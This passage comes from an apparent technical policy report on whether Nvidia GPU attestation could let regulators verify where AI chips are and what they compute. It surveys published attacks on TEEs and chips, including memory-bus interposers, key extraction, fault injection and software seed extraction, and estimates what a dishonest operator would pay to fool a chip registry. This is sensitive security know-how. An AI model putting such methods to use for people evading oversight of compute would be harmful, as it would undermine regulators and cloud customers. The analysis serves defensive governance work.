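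A regulator could still run the same checks remotely. It would send the nonce and receive the report and certificates through the Prover, who could delay or withhold them but could not alter them without invalidating a signature. The regulator would depend on Nvidia for the root certificate, revocation status and reference manifests. Nertney describes a local option for isolated networks but cautions that a verifier there may have out-of-date revocation data.

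### What the report contains and what it lacks

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists every field in the token that the verifier produces. Most fields record whether a particular check succeeded. The table groups the fields that describe the GPU.

| Subject | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|
| Identity | Hardware model and a unique identifier for the GPU |
| Certificates | Expiry dates, and whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate and why |
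| Firmware | Driver and VBIOS versions, and whether the measurements match the manifests |
| Settings | Whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is enabled |
| Freshness | Whether the report contains the verifier's nonce |
| Connections | Optionally, identifiers for the GPU's links to the switches that join it to other GPUs |

The token does not include the GPU's location, its owner, the programs it ran, the amount of computing it did, or the time since its last reset. An H100 that spent last month training a large model would produce the same measurements as one that spent the month in a box, if both had the same configuration and started the same firmware. Their tokens would differ only in the identifier, nonce, certificates and signature.

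Nvidia designed the report for a customer who knows which program it is about to run and needs to know whether the GPU is fit to run it. A regulator would want the GPU's performance counters, which measure how code behaves on it, but CC-On disables them in case an operator uses them to spy on customers. Anyone using the counters to estimate how much training a GPU had done would have to run it in CC-DevTools, a mode meant for development, or persuade Nvidia to report the counts in some protected form.

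The missing reset time also limits how long a report is useful. Suppose a regulator receives a good report from a GPU in CC-On mode at noon. The operator can switch the mode off and reset the GPU at 12:05, and the report will still be valid as a record of the GPU's state at noon. To detect the change, the regulator would need to challenge the GPU again, at times the Prover cannot predict, or rely on software inside the confidential virtual machine that keeps its encrypted session with the GPU open. A reset destroys the session's keys, so an unbroken session is some evidence that the GPU has not reset since the session began.

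### The joint between the GPU and its host

The H100 can run in confidential mode only with a CPU that has its own TEE, such as Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's SEV-SNP, to host the confidential virtual machine. The driver runs inside that machine. When it loads, it carries out a key exchange with the GPU System Processor, and both sides derive session keys from the result. Gu and colleagues counted 44 of them, which protect separate channels for commands, data and error messages.

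The GPU's report covers only the GPU, and the CPU has its own attestation. An Intel CPU produces a signed statement, called a quote, that includes a measurement of the software the virtual machine loaded at launch. According to Intel, the two TEEs are independent, and a customer would ordinarily need two services to check them. A verifier can learn about the workload only from the CPU's attestation, because the program that sends work to the GPU is in the virtual machine.

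Intel's Trust Authority service verifies the TDX quote itself, forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's remote service, and returns one token with both results. It issues no token if Nvidia's service is unavailable. The security firm CENSUS tested joint attestation on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel CPUs and H100s, using Intel's and Nvidia's services, and reported that the core steps worked as expected.

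A single token covering both the CPU and the GPU does not establish that they belong to the same machine. Suppose a company has a server in Malaysia whose virtual machine runs software that a regulator has approved, and an H100 in another country attached to a server running whatever the company likes. The company sends the regulator's nonce to both places and submits the two replies together. The CPU quote and the GPU report are both genuine, but the approved software has never used that GPU.

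To prevent this, the CPU's evidence needs to cover the GPU's evidence. The approved software could check the GPU's report over its encrypted session with that GPU and include a hash of the report in its own quote. (A TDX quote has a field for data that the virtual machine chooses.) The regulator would then know that approved software examined this particular GPU and held a session with it. The regulator would have to approve the complete contents of the virtual machine, including the driver, since a modified driver could supply a report from another GPU.

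Two weaknesses remain. The session shows that the virtual machine is talking to a particular GPU, but the operator controls the connection between them and could in principle stretch it over a longer distance, though this would make it much slower. The arrangement also fails if anyone extracts the CPU's attestation key, as the TEE.fail researchers did in 2025 with a device on a server's memory bus. The holder of that key could sign a quote for approved software that isn't running anywhere and attach a genuine report from any GPU. Gu and colleagues likewise note that compromising the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protections, and they cite many published attacks on both AMD's and Intel's versions.

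### What outside researchers could measure

Nvidia publishes overviews of its GPU attestation system but few specifications, so the best independent evidence comes from Gu and colleagues' experiments. They used a server with AMD CPUs and eight H100s, and assigned one of the GPUs to a confidential virtual machine.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall between the host and the GPU. A host normally controls a GPU by reading and writing registers, small storage locations that hold settings and status information. The researchers wrote a program that acted like a hostile operator and tried to read the whole 16-megabyte register area four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads (roughly 333,000) returned a non-zero value. With the mode on, 99.78% returned zero and only 1,042 locations still gave a value. The researchers could not determine what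 most of those registers do, and they ask Nvidia to explain why the host needs them.

They also examined six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so both sides leave data in a shared area, called a staging or bounce buffer, that the operator can see. Everything sensitive in that buffer should be encrypted.

| Route | Finding |
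|---|---|
| Management commands | Nvidia encrypts the commands, but the operator can read and change the information that organises their queue |
| Memory transfers made by the GPU System Processor | The contents are secure, but transfers of 4,096 bytes take visibly longer than small ones |
| Memory error messages | The contents are secure, but the operator can see when a new error arrives |
| Automatic movement of data between CPU and GPU memory | The main queues are secure, but the queue that sets them up is exposed, though its commands carry an authentication code |
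| Commands to wipe freed memory | The operator can read the commands and interfere with the signals that the wipe is complete |
| Transfers by customers' own programs | Unknown, because Nvidia's software for these programs is closed |

An operator could use these gaps to track when a GPU is active and, in some cases, to guess the type of management command. By changing the queue information, the operator might also make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. These leaks are real but partial for a cloud customer, and they do less harm to attestation because none of the findings gave the researchers a signing key or a way to alter a signed report. The researchers reported all of the findings to Nvidia.

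Gu and colleagues could not examine the firmware on the GPU's security processors, the most important part for a governance scheme, because it is closed. They had to rely on indirect evidence, and their sources sometimes conflict. According to an Nvidia conference talk, the Foundation Security Processor handles attestation, but according to the patents, SEC2 does. Gu and colleagues think Nvidia moved the function between designs and that this doesn't affect security, because both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

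The claim that only SEC2 can read the device identity key has the same kind of support. The researchers could extract reports and certificates and study how they fit together, but they could not watch the chip store or use the key. A verifier who relies on SEC2's exclusive control of the H100's key is therefore relying mainly on Nvidia's own account, which may well be accurate.

### The attacks Nvidia excludes

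Nertney and Mandakolathur's threat model for the GPU's confidential mode covers software attacks, "basic physical attacks", software rollback attacks, cryptographic attacks, and the rollback or replay of data. It excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service.

One basic physical attack uses an interposer, a device fitted between two components to record the traffic on their connection. Nvidia aims to prevent interposers on PCIe, the standard link between CPU and GPU, and on DDR memory from leaking data or code. The GPU's own encryption protects the PCIe traffic. DDR memory belongs to the CPU, so Nvidia depends on Intel's or AMD's protections there, and the TEE.fail attack succeeded against that memory.

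The white paper does not list the sophisticated attacks, but Gu and colleagues, summarizing the threat model, give the example of removing a chip's packaging to probe its internal connections or the high-bandwidth memory inside the package. Nvidia does not encrypt that memory, reasoning that common tools such as interposers cannot reach it. The researchers add that modern packaging makes this kind of probing difficult and that the attacker would probably destroy the chip.

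That argument is good in a cloud data centre, where an operator who wants one customer's data would have to ruin an expensive GPU, perhaps several, and the data might be gone by the time the attack worked. It is weaker against a Prover with 4,096 GPUs, which can lose some chips while it learns the technique and wants a key that never changes. If the attack destroys a chip but extracts its device identity key, a server can keep answering challenges as that chip, and the registry will still show a healthy GPU.

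Nvidia has built countermeasures against fault injection into its GPUs since before Hopper. But it excludes these laboratory attacks from its threat model, so it does not promise that the GPUs will withstand them.

The exclusion of denial of service is also a bigger problem for governance than for the cloud. Nertney and Mandakolathur give the examples of an operator cutting off a customer's network access or the GPU's power. That customer knows about the failure and can rent elsewhere, but a regulator whose challenge goes unanswered cannot tell whether the GPU has broken, lost its connection, moved to another country or gone into a forbidden cluster. Any scheme based on attestation therefore needs rules for how many challenges a Prover may miss and how soon it must explain them.

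### Blackwell, Rubin and other makers' chips

The attestation report changed little in Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process for one GPU as identical to Hopper's, with the same software and claims. A Blackwell token therefore omits the same information as a Hopper token, including the GPU's location, owner and workload.

The larger changes concern groups of GPUs, which large models need. Nvidia connects these GPUs with fast links called NVLink, through chips called NVSwitches. On Hopper, a customer can put eight GPUs and four switches into one confidential virtual machine in a mode called Protected PCIe, which encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not among the GPUs. Blackwell also encrypts the NVLink traffic, for up to eight GPUs per virtual machine.

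The switches need checking too, and Nvidia's *nvSwitch Claims* sets out a separate list of fields for their reports. Google Cloud, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, has distinct attestation formats for a single GPU, for Protected PCIe and for several GPUs with encrypted links. If the company in Malaysia ran its 4,096 GPUs as Hopper servers in Protected PCIe mode, the authority would have to check 512 CPU quotes, 4,096 GPU reports and 2,048 switch reports, and then confirm which of them belonged together. The optional field that identifies a GPU's links to its switches could help match the reports within each server, but it would not show which servers were working together on one training run.

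Blackwell also supports a more direct connection to the CPU, which Intel calls TDX Connect and AMD calls SEV-TIO. A trusted component on the CPU's side authenticates the GPU and checks its measurements, then passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which makes the final decision on whether to trust the GPU. The hardware encrypts the link, and the GPU can read the virtual machine's private memory without a staging buffer. This would tie the two attestations together more strongly, because the CPU platform would establish which GPU it is connected to.

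Nvidia first released Blackwell's single-GPU mode for general use with the older staging buffers instead of the encrypted link. Gu and colleagues note that version 590 of Nvidia's driver still used these buffers for both generations, and that Linux gained initial support for the encrypted link and device authentication in February 2026.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) also found staging buffers in use on a server with Intel CPUs and eight B200s, a Blackwell model. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, and they measured speed but did not test whether the protections hold. Confidential mode slowed inference by about 1 to 3% with properly configured software and by 30 to 40% in standard configurations. Training on all eight GPUs slowed by 10 to 13%, because the GPUs exchange a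 lot of data during training and have to encrypt all of it. A rule requiring confidential mode everywhere would therefore most slow training, the activity that regulators most want to check.

Nertney and Mandakolathur's paper covers GPUs only up to the Blackwell generation, so its account of the threat model and the modes may not apply to Rubin, the next generation. Nvidia's documents on Rubin are the place to check whether the attestation report has gained any fields about the workload or the surrounding machine, and whether sophisticated physical attacks are still out of scope.

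Other makers' accelerators are harder to compare. Google's *Confidential VM attestation* guide, for instance, explains how customers can check the driver and VBIOS of the Nvidia GPUs they rent. For Google's own TPU v5p, a verifier has to rely on a similar link between the server's Titan chip and the accelerators beside it. AMD takes part in Nvidia's scheme as a CPU maker, and its plans for Caliptra don't settle whether its AI accelerators will have a comparable identity key.

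## Extracting the key

Any accelerator's attestation can be trusted only if the key that signs it stays secret. In the autumn of 2025, two groups of university researchers showed that someone who can open a server can attack the CPU's attestation keys with equipment costing less than $1,000. Neither group attacked the key in a GPU's fuses, but one ran GPU work without any protection while Nvidia's attestation still passed.

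### Why encrypted memory leaks

A server's main memory sits on modules that plug into the motherboard, so anyone who opens the case can fit an interposer between a module and the CPU and record the traffic. TEEs encrypt what they write to these modules for this reason. Intel's current server CPUs use AES-XTS, in which the ciphertext depends on a secret memory key, the data and the memory address, but not on when the data is written. *SecDDR* (2022), a proposal for lower-overhead memory protection, warns that writing the same data twice to the same address therefore produces the same ciphertext.

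Memory encryption can reveal a secret if the same table entry has the same ciphertext each time it is fetched. A signing program often works through a secret number one digit at a time, fetching an entry from a table in memory for each digit. Suppose the digits run from 0 to 3 and the corresponding entries are encrypted as QX, 7B, M4 and T9. An eavesdropper who sees M4, 7B and M4 knows, without decrypting anything, that the first and third digits are equal. If the eavesdropper has also worked out which ciphertext stands for which entry, they know that the digits are 2, 1 and 2, which is 38 in base 4. If the encryption mixed fresh randomness into every write, the ciphertexts from the same three fetches would look unrelated.

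The number matters because of how ECDSA, the signature scheme that Intel uses here, works. For each signature, the signer picks a new secret number k and computes

s = (z + r × d) / k,

where d is the long-term secret key, z comes from the hash of the message, and r is a public number that accompanies the signature. The arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a fixed prime. Rearranging gives

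d = (s × k − z) / r.

Everything on the right is public except k, so anyone who learns k for one signature can calculate the long-term key. For example, if the prime is 101, z = 33, r = 20 and k = 38, a signer whose key is 58 gets s = 50. An eavesdropper who knows k calculates 50 × 38 − 33 = 1,867, which leaves a remainder of 49 when divided by 101. Since 20 × 58 = 1,160 also leaves 49, the key is 58. The same calculation works for real keys, which are far too long to guess.

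Intel's earlier memory encryption, for personal computers, did not have this weakness. According to *Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel moved to the deterministic method so that it could protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

### TEE.fail

Chuang and colleagues, mainly at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, made their TEE.fail attack public in October 2025. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The equipment costs under $1,000 second-hand, and the researchers think hobbyists could assemble it. Earlier work had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000, an estimate that goes back to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019). That paper concerned a narrower leak, in which the attacker sees the memory addresses a program requests because these processors do not encrypt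 them.

Besides TDX, Intel sells an older TEE for servers, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protects part of a program, called an enclave. TDX and SGX both depend on one small enclave, signed by Intel, that holds a Provisioning Certification Key. This key certifies the keys used to sign quotes, roughly as the device identity key does in a GPU. But Intel's enclave runs on the CPU's ordinary cores and uses ordinary memory, so its secrets cross the connection that an interposer can monitor.

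The researchers extracted this key by observing a single signing operation on a fully updated machine with "UpToDate" status, the best in Intel's scheme. With the key, they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report they liked, on any computer, without a TEE. A verifier would see a valid certificate chain leading to Intel.

Chuang and colleagues then tried the key on working products. dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network, lets developers run software in TDX virtual machines, optionally with an Nvidia GPU in confidential mode. They presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as if it were their own. Two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, passed Nvidia attestation while their work ran without TEE protection.

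In this demonstration, the researchers broke the CPU's half of the evidence, which describes the software. The GPU report was genuine and its signing key never left the GPU, so Nvidia's cryptography did not fail. An interposer of this type could not easily compromise an H100's reports in the same way, because the H100 signs them on the die.

With a stolen CPU key, the company in Malaysia could falsify the third of its four claims, about what the accelerators computed, even if the authority required each CPU quote to include a hash of the GPU's report. The company would still need real GPUs to answer the nonces, so the authority would correctly learn that those 4,096 chips exist and are switched on somewhere.

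On AMD's newest server CPUs, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. Those keys belonged to the customer's software. AMD signs its attestation reports on a separate security processor, and the researchers do not claim to have extracted that processor's key.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

TEE.fail extended WireTap, an attack that largely the same team had published weeks earlier against servers with DDR4, the previous generation of memory. WireTap also uses a passive interposer, which only observes memory traffic. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains that WireTap recovers the key that SGX's Quoting Enclave uses to sign quotes directly, and that the forged quotes are indistinguishable from real ones. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*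 reports that extracting the key takes 45 minutes.

Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an active interposer that redirects memory requests, so the CPU reads or writes a different location from the one it addressed. This gave the researchers unrestricted access to memory that SGX was supposed to protect. Their earlier attack, BadRAM, made memory modules report false sizes in 2024. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, and KU Leuven presents Battering RAM as evidence that the underlying hardware was still exposed.

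| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Brief access to the motherboard, and control of the software | Physical access to the server, and control of the software | Physical access to the server, and control of the software |
| Equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the current generation |
| Result | Reading and writing of protected memory, which can expose attestation keys | The key that signs SGX quotes | The key that certifies SGX and TDX attestation keys, on fully updated machines |

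Battering RAM is the cheapest of these attacks, but it changes what happens in memory, which the CPU could detect. Intel says that a cryptographic integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models offers additional protection against it. Such a check catches altered data, so it would miss a passive interposer like the one used in TEE.fail, which worked against fifth-generation Xeons.

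None of these weaknesses is easy to fix. The Battering RAM researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek that software and firmware updates cannot remove the one they found. Chuang and colleagues expect interposer attacks to remain practical for the foreseeable future because, according to Intel, no update can change the memory encryption on existing CPUs.

### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD both responded that the three attacks are out of scope. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM fall outside what its memory encryption promises, cited a 2021 publication in which it had said so, and declined to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position for DDR5. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for its TEE, SEV-SNP.

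This is a fair answer for most customers, and both companies had published the limit in advance. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, defends the large clouds on the grounds that a stranger cannot walk into a Google data centre and attach devices to memory modules. But the post also puts the TEE.fail attack time at 15 minutes, so customers depend on the data centre's physical security and the honesty of its staff.

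Vendors can still release fixes for attacks they consider out of scope. In December 2025, AMD released firmware against a different physical attack that could let an attacker run code on its security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also places that attack outside the threat model and describes the fix as defence in depth. AMD seems to have treated the two attacks differently because firmware could help against only this one.

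For GPU work, Nvidia relies on the CPU to resist interposers on DDR memory, but Intel and AMD exclude that attack from their threat models, so none of the three companies has undertaken to stop it.

The answer is much weaker for a regulator, because the Prover owns the building and employs the guards. Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected, and says that owners can show which platforms they control by identifying their certificates. That is reassuring in a cloud, but an export-control authority would learn only that the party it suspects controls the machine.

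Several blockchain networks already face something like the regulator's problem, because they let any operator join from any location if the operator's machine presents a trusted attestation. Chuang and colleagues attacked two of them. On BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars in Ethereum transactions each month, a dishonest operator could extract secret settings and trade ahead of users undetected. On Secret, all the operators' enclaves share one master key, and the researchers recovered it after extracting a private key from a single enclave.

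After the disclosure, several networks began to check that a machine is in a recognised cloud, or to accept only listed CPUs that they know are in secure places. Both remedies depend on someone trustworthy guarding the machine. A regulator could use them only for data centres where its own inspectors control access, and attestation was meant to reduce the need for inspectors.

### Software that reached the fuses

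In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the secret underlying AMD's attestation scheme from a Milan server CPU, AMD's first generation with SEV-SNP. The attack required full control of the host and its stored firmware, which any owner has.

AMD burns a 256-bit root seed into each chip's fuses. The chip hashes the seed repeatedly before releasing a value to its firmware, and newer firmware receives a value that has gone through fewer hashes. Leaving aside the separate firmware layers, the value for version v, with versions numbered from 0 to 255, is

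value(v) = H applied (255 − v) times to the root seed.

Firmware at version 4 can hash its value once more to get the value for version 3, but it cannot compute the value for version 5, because reversing the hash is infeasible. An attacker who breaks old firmware can therefore sign only as that version or an older one, so a verifier who demands a recent version is safe. But anyone who has the root seed can compute the value for every version, including ones that AMD has not released yet. Shen and Qin forged reports in this way.

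To protect the seed, AMD's start-up code locks the fuses against reading before other firmware runs, and the lock worked when the researchers tested it. But AMD did not restrict writing in the same way, and that omission was enough to reveal the seed. Gu and colleagues believe that only one processor in the H100 can reach its device identity key, but this relies on a similar arrangement that outsiders have had far less chance to test.

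Shen and Qin first had to run their own code on AMD's security processor, through a decryption flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. The flaw is in the permanent start-up code, so AMD cannot remove it from chips already sold. AMD instead raised the version number, which limited anyone exploiting the flaw to old keys. When Shen and Qin reported the seed extraction in April 2026, AMD replied that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", since the attack starts from a known vulnerability. The reply doesn't address the new finding that an attacker can now get past that limit. AMD's two later generations have an extra check that closes the decryption flaw, and Shen and Qin demonstrated the seed extraction only on Milan.

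### Reading the chip itself

An attacker who can't use a software flaw or exposed memory can still measure the chip while it signs, or open it and examine it. The best-known recent example of the first approach is EUCLEAK, published in 2024 by Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security laboratory. He recovered ECDSA keys from the YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to accounts, by recording the electromagnetic field around its Infineon security chip for a few minutes. The attack worked because the time the chip took to divide by k in the signature formula varied slightly with the value of k. The equipment cost about €10,000, and the attacker had to open the device. The flaw had been in Infineon's cryptographic code for 14 years, through about 80 security certifications at the highest levels.

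EUCLEAK is relevant to GPUs because a side-channel attack usually leaves the chip working, and because the Prover can request as many signed reports as it likes from its own GPU. The attestation key is more exposed than the device identity key because it signs every report, but a stolen one would be useful only until verifiers stopped accepting the old measurements. It is unclear from Nvidia's published overviews whether its signing circuits leak in this way.

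Chip makers have long used lasers and ion beams to find manufacturing defects. In *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle* (2021), Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues used one such laser technique to recover keys from three hardware platforms without knowing the chips' layouts. They first trained their software on a sample device whose key they knew. The result is evidence against the common hope that modern chips are too complicated for outsiders to find their keys. A company with 4,096 GPUs has plenty of samples but would not know any of their keys, so it would need another way to train the software.

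A focused ion beam can cut into a chip, expose its wiring and alter its connections. In 2024 Raspberry Pi, the British maker of low-cost computers, offered a prize, eventually $20,000, to anyone who could read a secret from the one-time-programmable memory of its RP2350 microcontroller. It announced four winning entries in January 2025. Three used fault injection, which disturbs the chip's operation. In the fourth, the security firm IOActive used an ion beam to make the stored bits visible, and said that an attacker with the right laboratory could extract them within days.

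The RP2350 is a cheap chip made on an old manufacturing process, unlike the H100, so the result does not transfer directly. It does show that someone can read the contents of fuse-like memory without ever switching the chip on. Encrypting the stored secret would slow an attacker down, but the chip must also hold the decryption key.

The published evidence does not show that anyone has extracted a data-centre GPU's identity key. Three groups had good reason to mention an extraction, and none reports one. Chuang and colleagues borrowed a GPU's attestation report instead of forging one. Gu and colleagues studied the H100's confidential mode closely but did not obtain a signing key. Tee and Happel, whose fingerprinting proposal starts from the risk that keys leak, say only that ion beams and laser microscopes could potentially extract them. They cite the 2021 laser work and a study of countermeasures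 for a RISC-V processor core, neither of which concerns a GPU. These three papers do not cover the whole field, and an intelligence agency that had extracted a key would probably not publish the result.

### What a copied key is worth

A Prover's decision depends on how many chips one extraction covers. Let F be the cost of developing the method, c the cost of each extraction once the method works, V the value to the Prover of hiding one chip, and N the number of chips it wants to hide. If every chip has its own key, the attack pays when

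N × (V − c) > F.

If one key serves a whole class of chips, it pays when

N × V > F + c.

The figures in this table are invented to show the difference. Developing the method costs $2 million, and hiding a chip is worth $10,000.

| Keys | Cost per extraction | Chips needed to break even | Total cost for 4,096 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per chip | $500 | 211 | $4.0 million |
| One per chip | $9,000 | 2,000 | $38.9 million |
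| One per chip | $12,000 | Never | $51.2 million |
| One for the class | $1 million | 300 | $3.0 million |

Hiding all 4,096 chips is worth about $41 million on these figures. If each chip has its own key, extraction is unprofitable once it costs more than $10,000 per chip, however many chips the company has. If the chips share a key, even a million-dollar extraction pays for itself after 300 chips. This is a strong reason to give every chip its own secret and to keep shared secrets out of the hardware. AMD gave each Milan CPU its own root seed, but the permanent start-up code contains a key that is identical on every Milan CPU. According to Shen and Qin, anyone who gets that key from one CPU could use it to subvert firmware decryption on all of them.

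Attacks that destroy the chip look much less useful for evading a registry, because the company loses the GPU it wanted to hide. It might still use the stolen identity to cover for an unregistered chip. Otherwise, destroying a chip makes sense mainly for research or to obtain a secret that other chips share. A laboratory method that leaves the chip working would be much more dangerous to a registry, even if it cost more.

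The memory-bus attacks are at the cheap end. The Malaysian company's 4,096 GPUs would sit in 512 eight-GPU servers. One person could attack all of them in 128 hours at 15 minutes per server, the time given in the forum post. If that person's time costs $100 an hour, the total with equipment is $13,800, or about $3.40 per GPU. Moving the equipment and restarting the servers would add to this, but even a hundred times the cost per GPU would be small beside the $10,000. These attacks only allow someone to falsify accounts of what the GPUs computed, because they don't extract the GPUs' own keys.

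The company might not need 512 extractions. If the authority accepts any quote whose certificates lead back to Intel, one stolen key can sign for every server, so a key that Intel issued to one platform works like a class key. The authority can prevent this by recording each server's CPU certificate in the chip registry next to its GPUs and refusing quotes that use any other certificate. This requires almost no resources and multiplies the attacker's work by 512, but it would not stop a company willing to spend 128 hours extracting keys.

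F also falls over time, because security researchers normally publish their methods. The Battering RAM researchers released everything needed to build their interposer, and Shen and Qin shared the source code of their attack, so the next attacker pays almost nothing to develop the method. A registry that expects accelerators to stay in use for several years has to assume that some attack costing millions to develop today will cost very little before those chips are retired.

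For a state trying to train a forbidden model, V may be impossible to price sensibly. Raising c from $500 to $12,000 per chip would add about $47 million to the cost of hiding 4,096 chips. That might deter a smuggler, but it would be a small expense for a national AI programme. Time would constrain the state more. If each extraction takes a laboratory several days and only a few laboratories can do the work, extracting 4,096 separate keys would take years.

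## Fault injection

A state without the laboratory time to copy 4,096 keys might instead get its chips to run altered firmware, so that they sign false reports with their genuine keys. Chips normally run only firmware signed by their maker, but an attacker can sometimes bypass this check by disturbing the chip for an instant as it starts up.

### How a disturbed chip accepts unsigned firmware

A chip works reliably only while its supply voltage, clock, temperature and electromagnetic surroundings stay within set limits. Outside those limits, it may flip a bit, corrupt an instruction or skip one. *Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores* (2025) describes four ways to cause these faults. A voltage glitch briefly pushes the power supply out of range, and a clock glitch adds stray pulses to the signal that paces the chip. An electromagnetic pulse induces currents in the chip's wires,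 and a laser induces them with light. All four require physical access, but only the laser requires opening the package.

The best moment for an attacker to inject a fault is when the chip decides whether to trust its next piece of firmware. Permanent code in the chip, called the boot ROM, loads that firmware and checks the maker's signature. At the end of the check, the chip compares two values and continues only if they match. A fault at that point can make the chip continue with firmware that failed the check. The attacker doesn't need to forge a signature, so the unforgeability theorem doesn't rule out this attack. Petrie and Aarne call it the most common physical attack on such checks. It would also threaten operating licences, which rely on the chip's firmware to stop an unlicensed chip from working.

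Getting altered firmware past the signature check isn't enough to produce a false report. In a DICE design, the altered firmware gets a different key, so the verifier detects the change. The attacker also needs either a second fault, in the hashing step, or a design in which the altered firmware itself fills in the report.

The obvious target on an H100 is the Foundation Security Processor's check of the driver's firmware images, but an attacker would also have to falsify the measurements behind the attestation key. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's threat model allows for an adversary who reflashes the GPU's start-up firmware or unplugs the GPU. A voltage glitch applied from the circuit board falls somewhere between those actions and the sophisticated physical attacks that Nvidia excludes.

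### False reports and leaked keys

Once unauthorised code runs on the processor that signs reports, the Prover may be able to read out the key or make the processor sign a false statement.

If the Prover can make the chip sign false claims but cannot extract the key, the exclusive-control assumption still holds. The company in Malaysia could claim that it had been running approved software when it had actually been training a model. But it would need the compromised chip on hand to answer every challenge, because each one contains a new nonce. The authority would still be right about which chips exist. Restarting the chip with genuine firmware would end the deception.

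Anyone who has a leaked key can sign with it on any computer, even after the chip is running genuine firmware again or has been scrapped. The company could then make any of its four false claims, as it could with the file of copied keys.

It is not always clear whether a fault attack has exposed a key or only let unauthorised code use it. A chip may let its firmware use a key but not read it, in which case unauthorised code can obtain signatures but not the key. That protection fails if a permitted operation reveals the key or something just as useful.

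### The 2021 attack on AMD's Secure Processor

The security processor that signs AMD's attestation reports starts before the CPU's main cores. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) disturbed this processor's supply voltage while its boot ROM checked AMD's public key. The processor accepted their key as AMD's, so it also accepted firmware they had signed.

The attack required access to the server's motherboard and some soldering. The main parts were a microcontroller costing about $30 and a $12 device for rewriting the firmware chip. Preparing one server took under four hours, and the attack then ran automatically. It worked on all three generations of AMD server CPUs that then supported confidential virtual machines (Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3).

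The researchers demonstrated both kinds of failure. On a Zen 2 machine, they replaced AMD's firmware with a version that ignored a customer's ban on debugging, which let them decrypt the customer's virtual machine. The customer's attestation check would still have passed, because the measurement covers the virtual machine but not the modified firmware.

They also extracted the keys that identify the CPUs. As proof, they published signatures over the title of their paper, which anyone can verify with public keys from AMD's servers. On the Zen 3 chip, they could calculate the keys for every possible firmware version. Their own firmware declared its version number, so they could choose the highest. In 2026, Shen and Qin reached a similar result on Zen 3 with software alone.

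Buhren and Krachenfels concluded that a valid signature on an attestation report no longer proved that the report came from a genuine AMD system. An attacker did not need access to the victim's server, because a key from any suitable CPU the attacker had bought would work. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement. The researchers recommended deriving the keys from a hash of the firmware, as DICE does, but then every harmless firmware update would also change the keys.

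Falsifying reports in this way would cost the company in Malaysia more than the memory-bus attacks. If its 512 servers had Zen 3 CPUs, each would need a microcontroller, for a total of about $15,400 in parts. At four hours per server and $100 an hour, labour would add $204,800. The total would be about $54 per GPU, still far below the $10,000 that hiding a GPU was worth in the earlier example. But the microcontrollers would be needed at each restart, so they would have to stay in the servers, where an inspector could find them. If the company extracted the keys instead, it could remove the microcontrollers afterwards. Servers built for H100s often have newer CPUs, which the 2021 paper does not cover.

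### How long an attacker has to wait

Most attempts fail, so the attacker resets the chip and tries again. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and let E be the average number of attempts needed. The attacker always makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − p, is back at the start. So

E = 1 + (1 − p) × E, which gives E = 1/p.

At r attempts a second, the expected time is

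1 / (p × r).

For example, if p = 1/10,000 and r = 10, the expected time is 10,000 / 10 = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. An attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within that time and a 95% chance within 50 minutes.

For AMD's processor, each attempt took 3.14 seconds, mostly because the motherboard limited how quickly it could be reset. With the timing tuned, 0.197% of attempts succeeded on Zen 1 and 0.129% on Zen 3. The formula gives average waits of 27 minutes for Zen 1 and 41 for Zen 3, while the researchers reported 13.5 and 46.5. They warn that successes did not come evenly over time, which breaks the formula's assumption that attempts are independent. The Zen 3 rate also rests on only six successes in 4,653 attempts. The formula still gives the right order of magnitude, and either wait is short for someone who owns the server.

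It leaves out the time needed to find the right settings. On each CPU, the researchers needed up to six hours for their first success. In the earlier cost calculation, that search counts partly toward F, the cost of developing the method, and the waiting time counts toward c, the cost per chip.

### faulTPM and permanent flaws

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores keys for a computer and can attest to the software the computer started. Many recent PCs have no separate TPM chip and run its functions as firmware on the CPU's security processor. In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) used the 2021 voltage attack against these firmware TPMs on AMD laptops and desktops.

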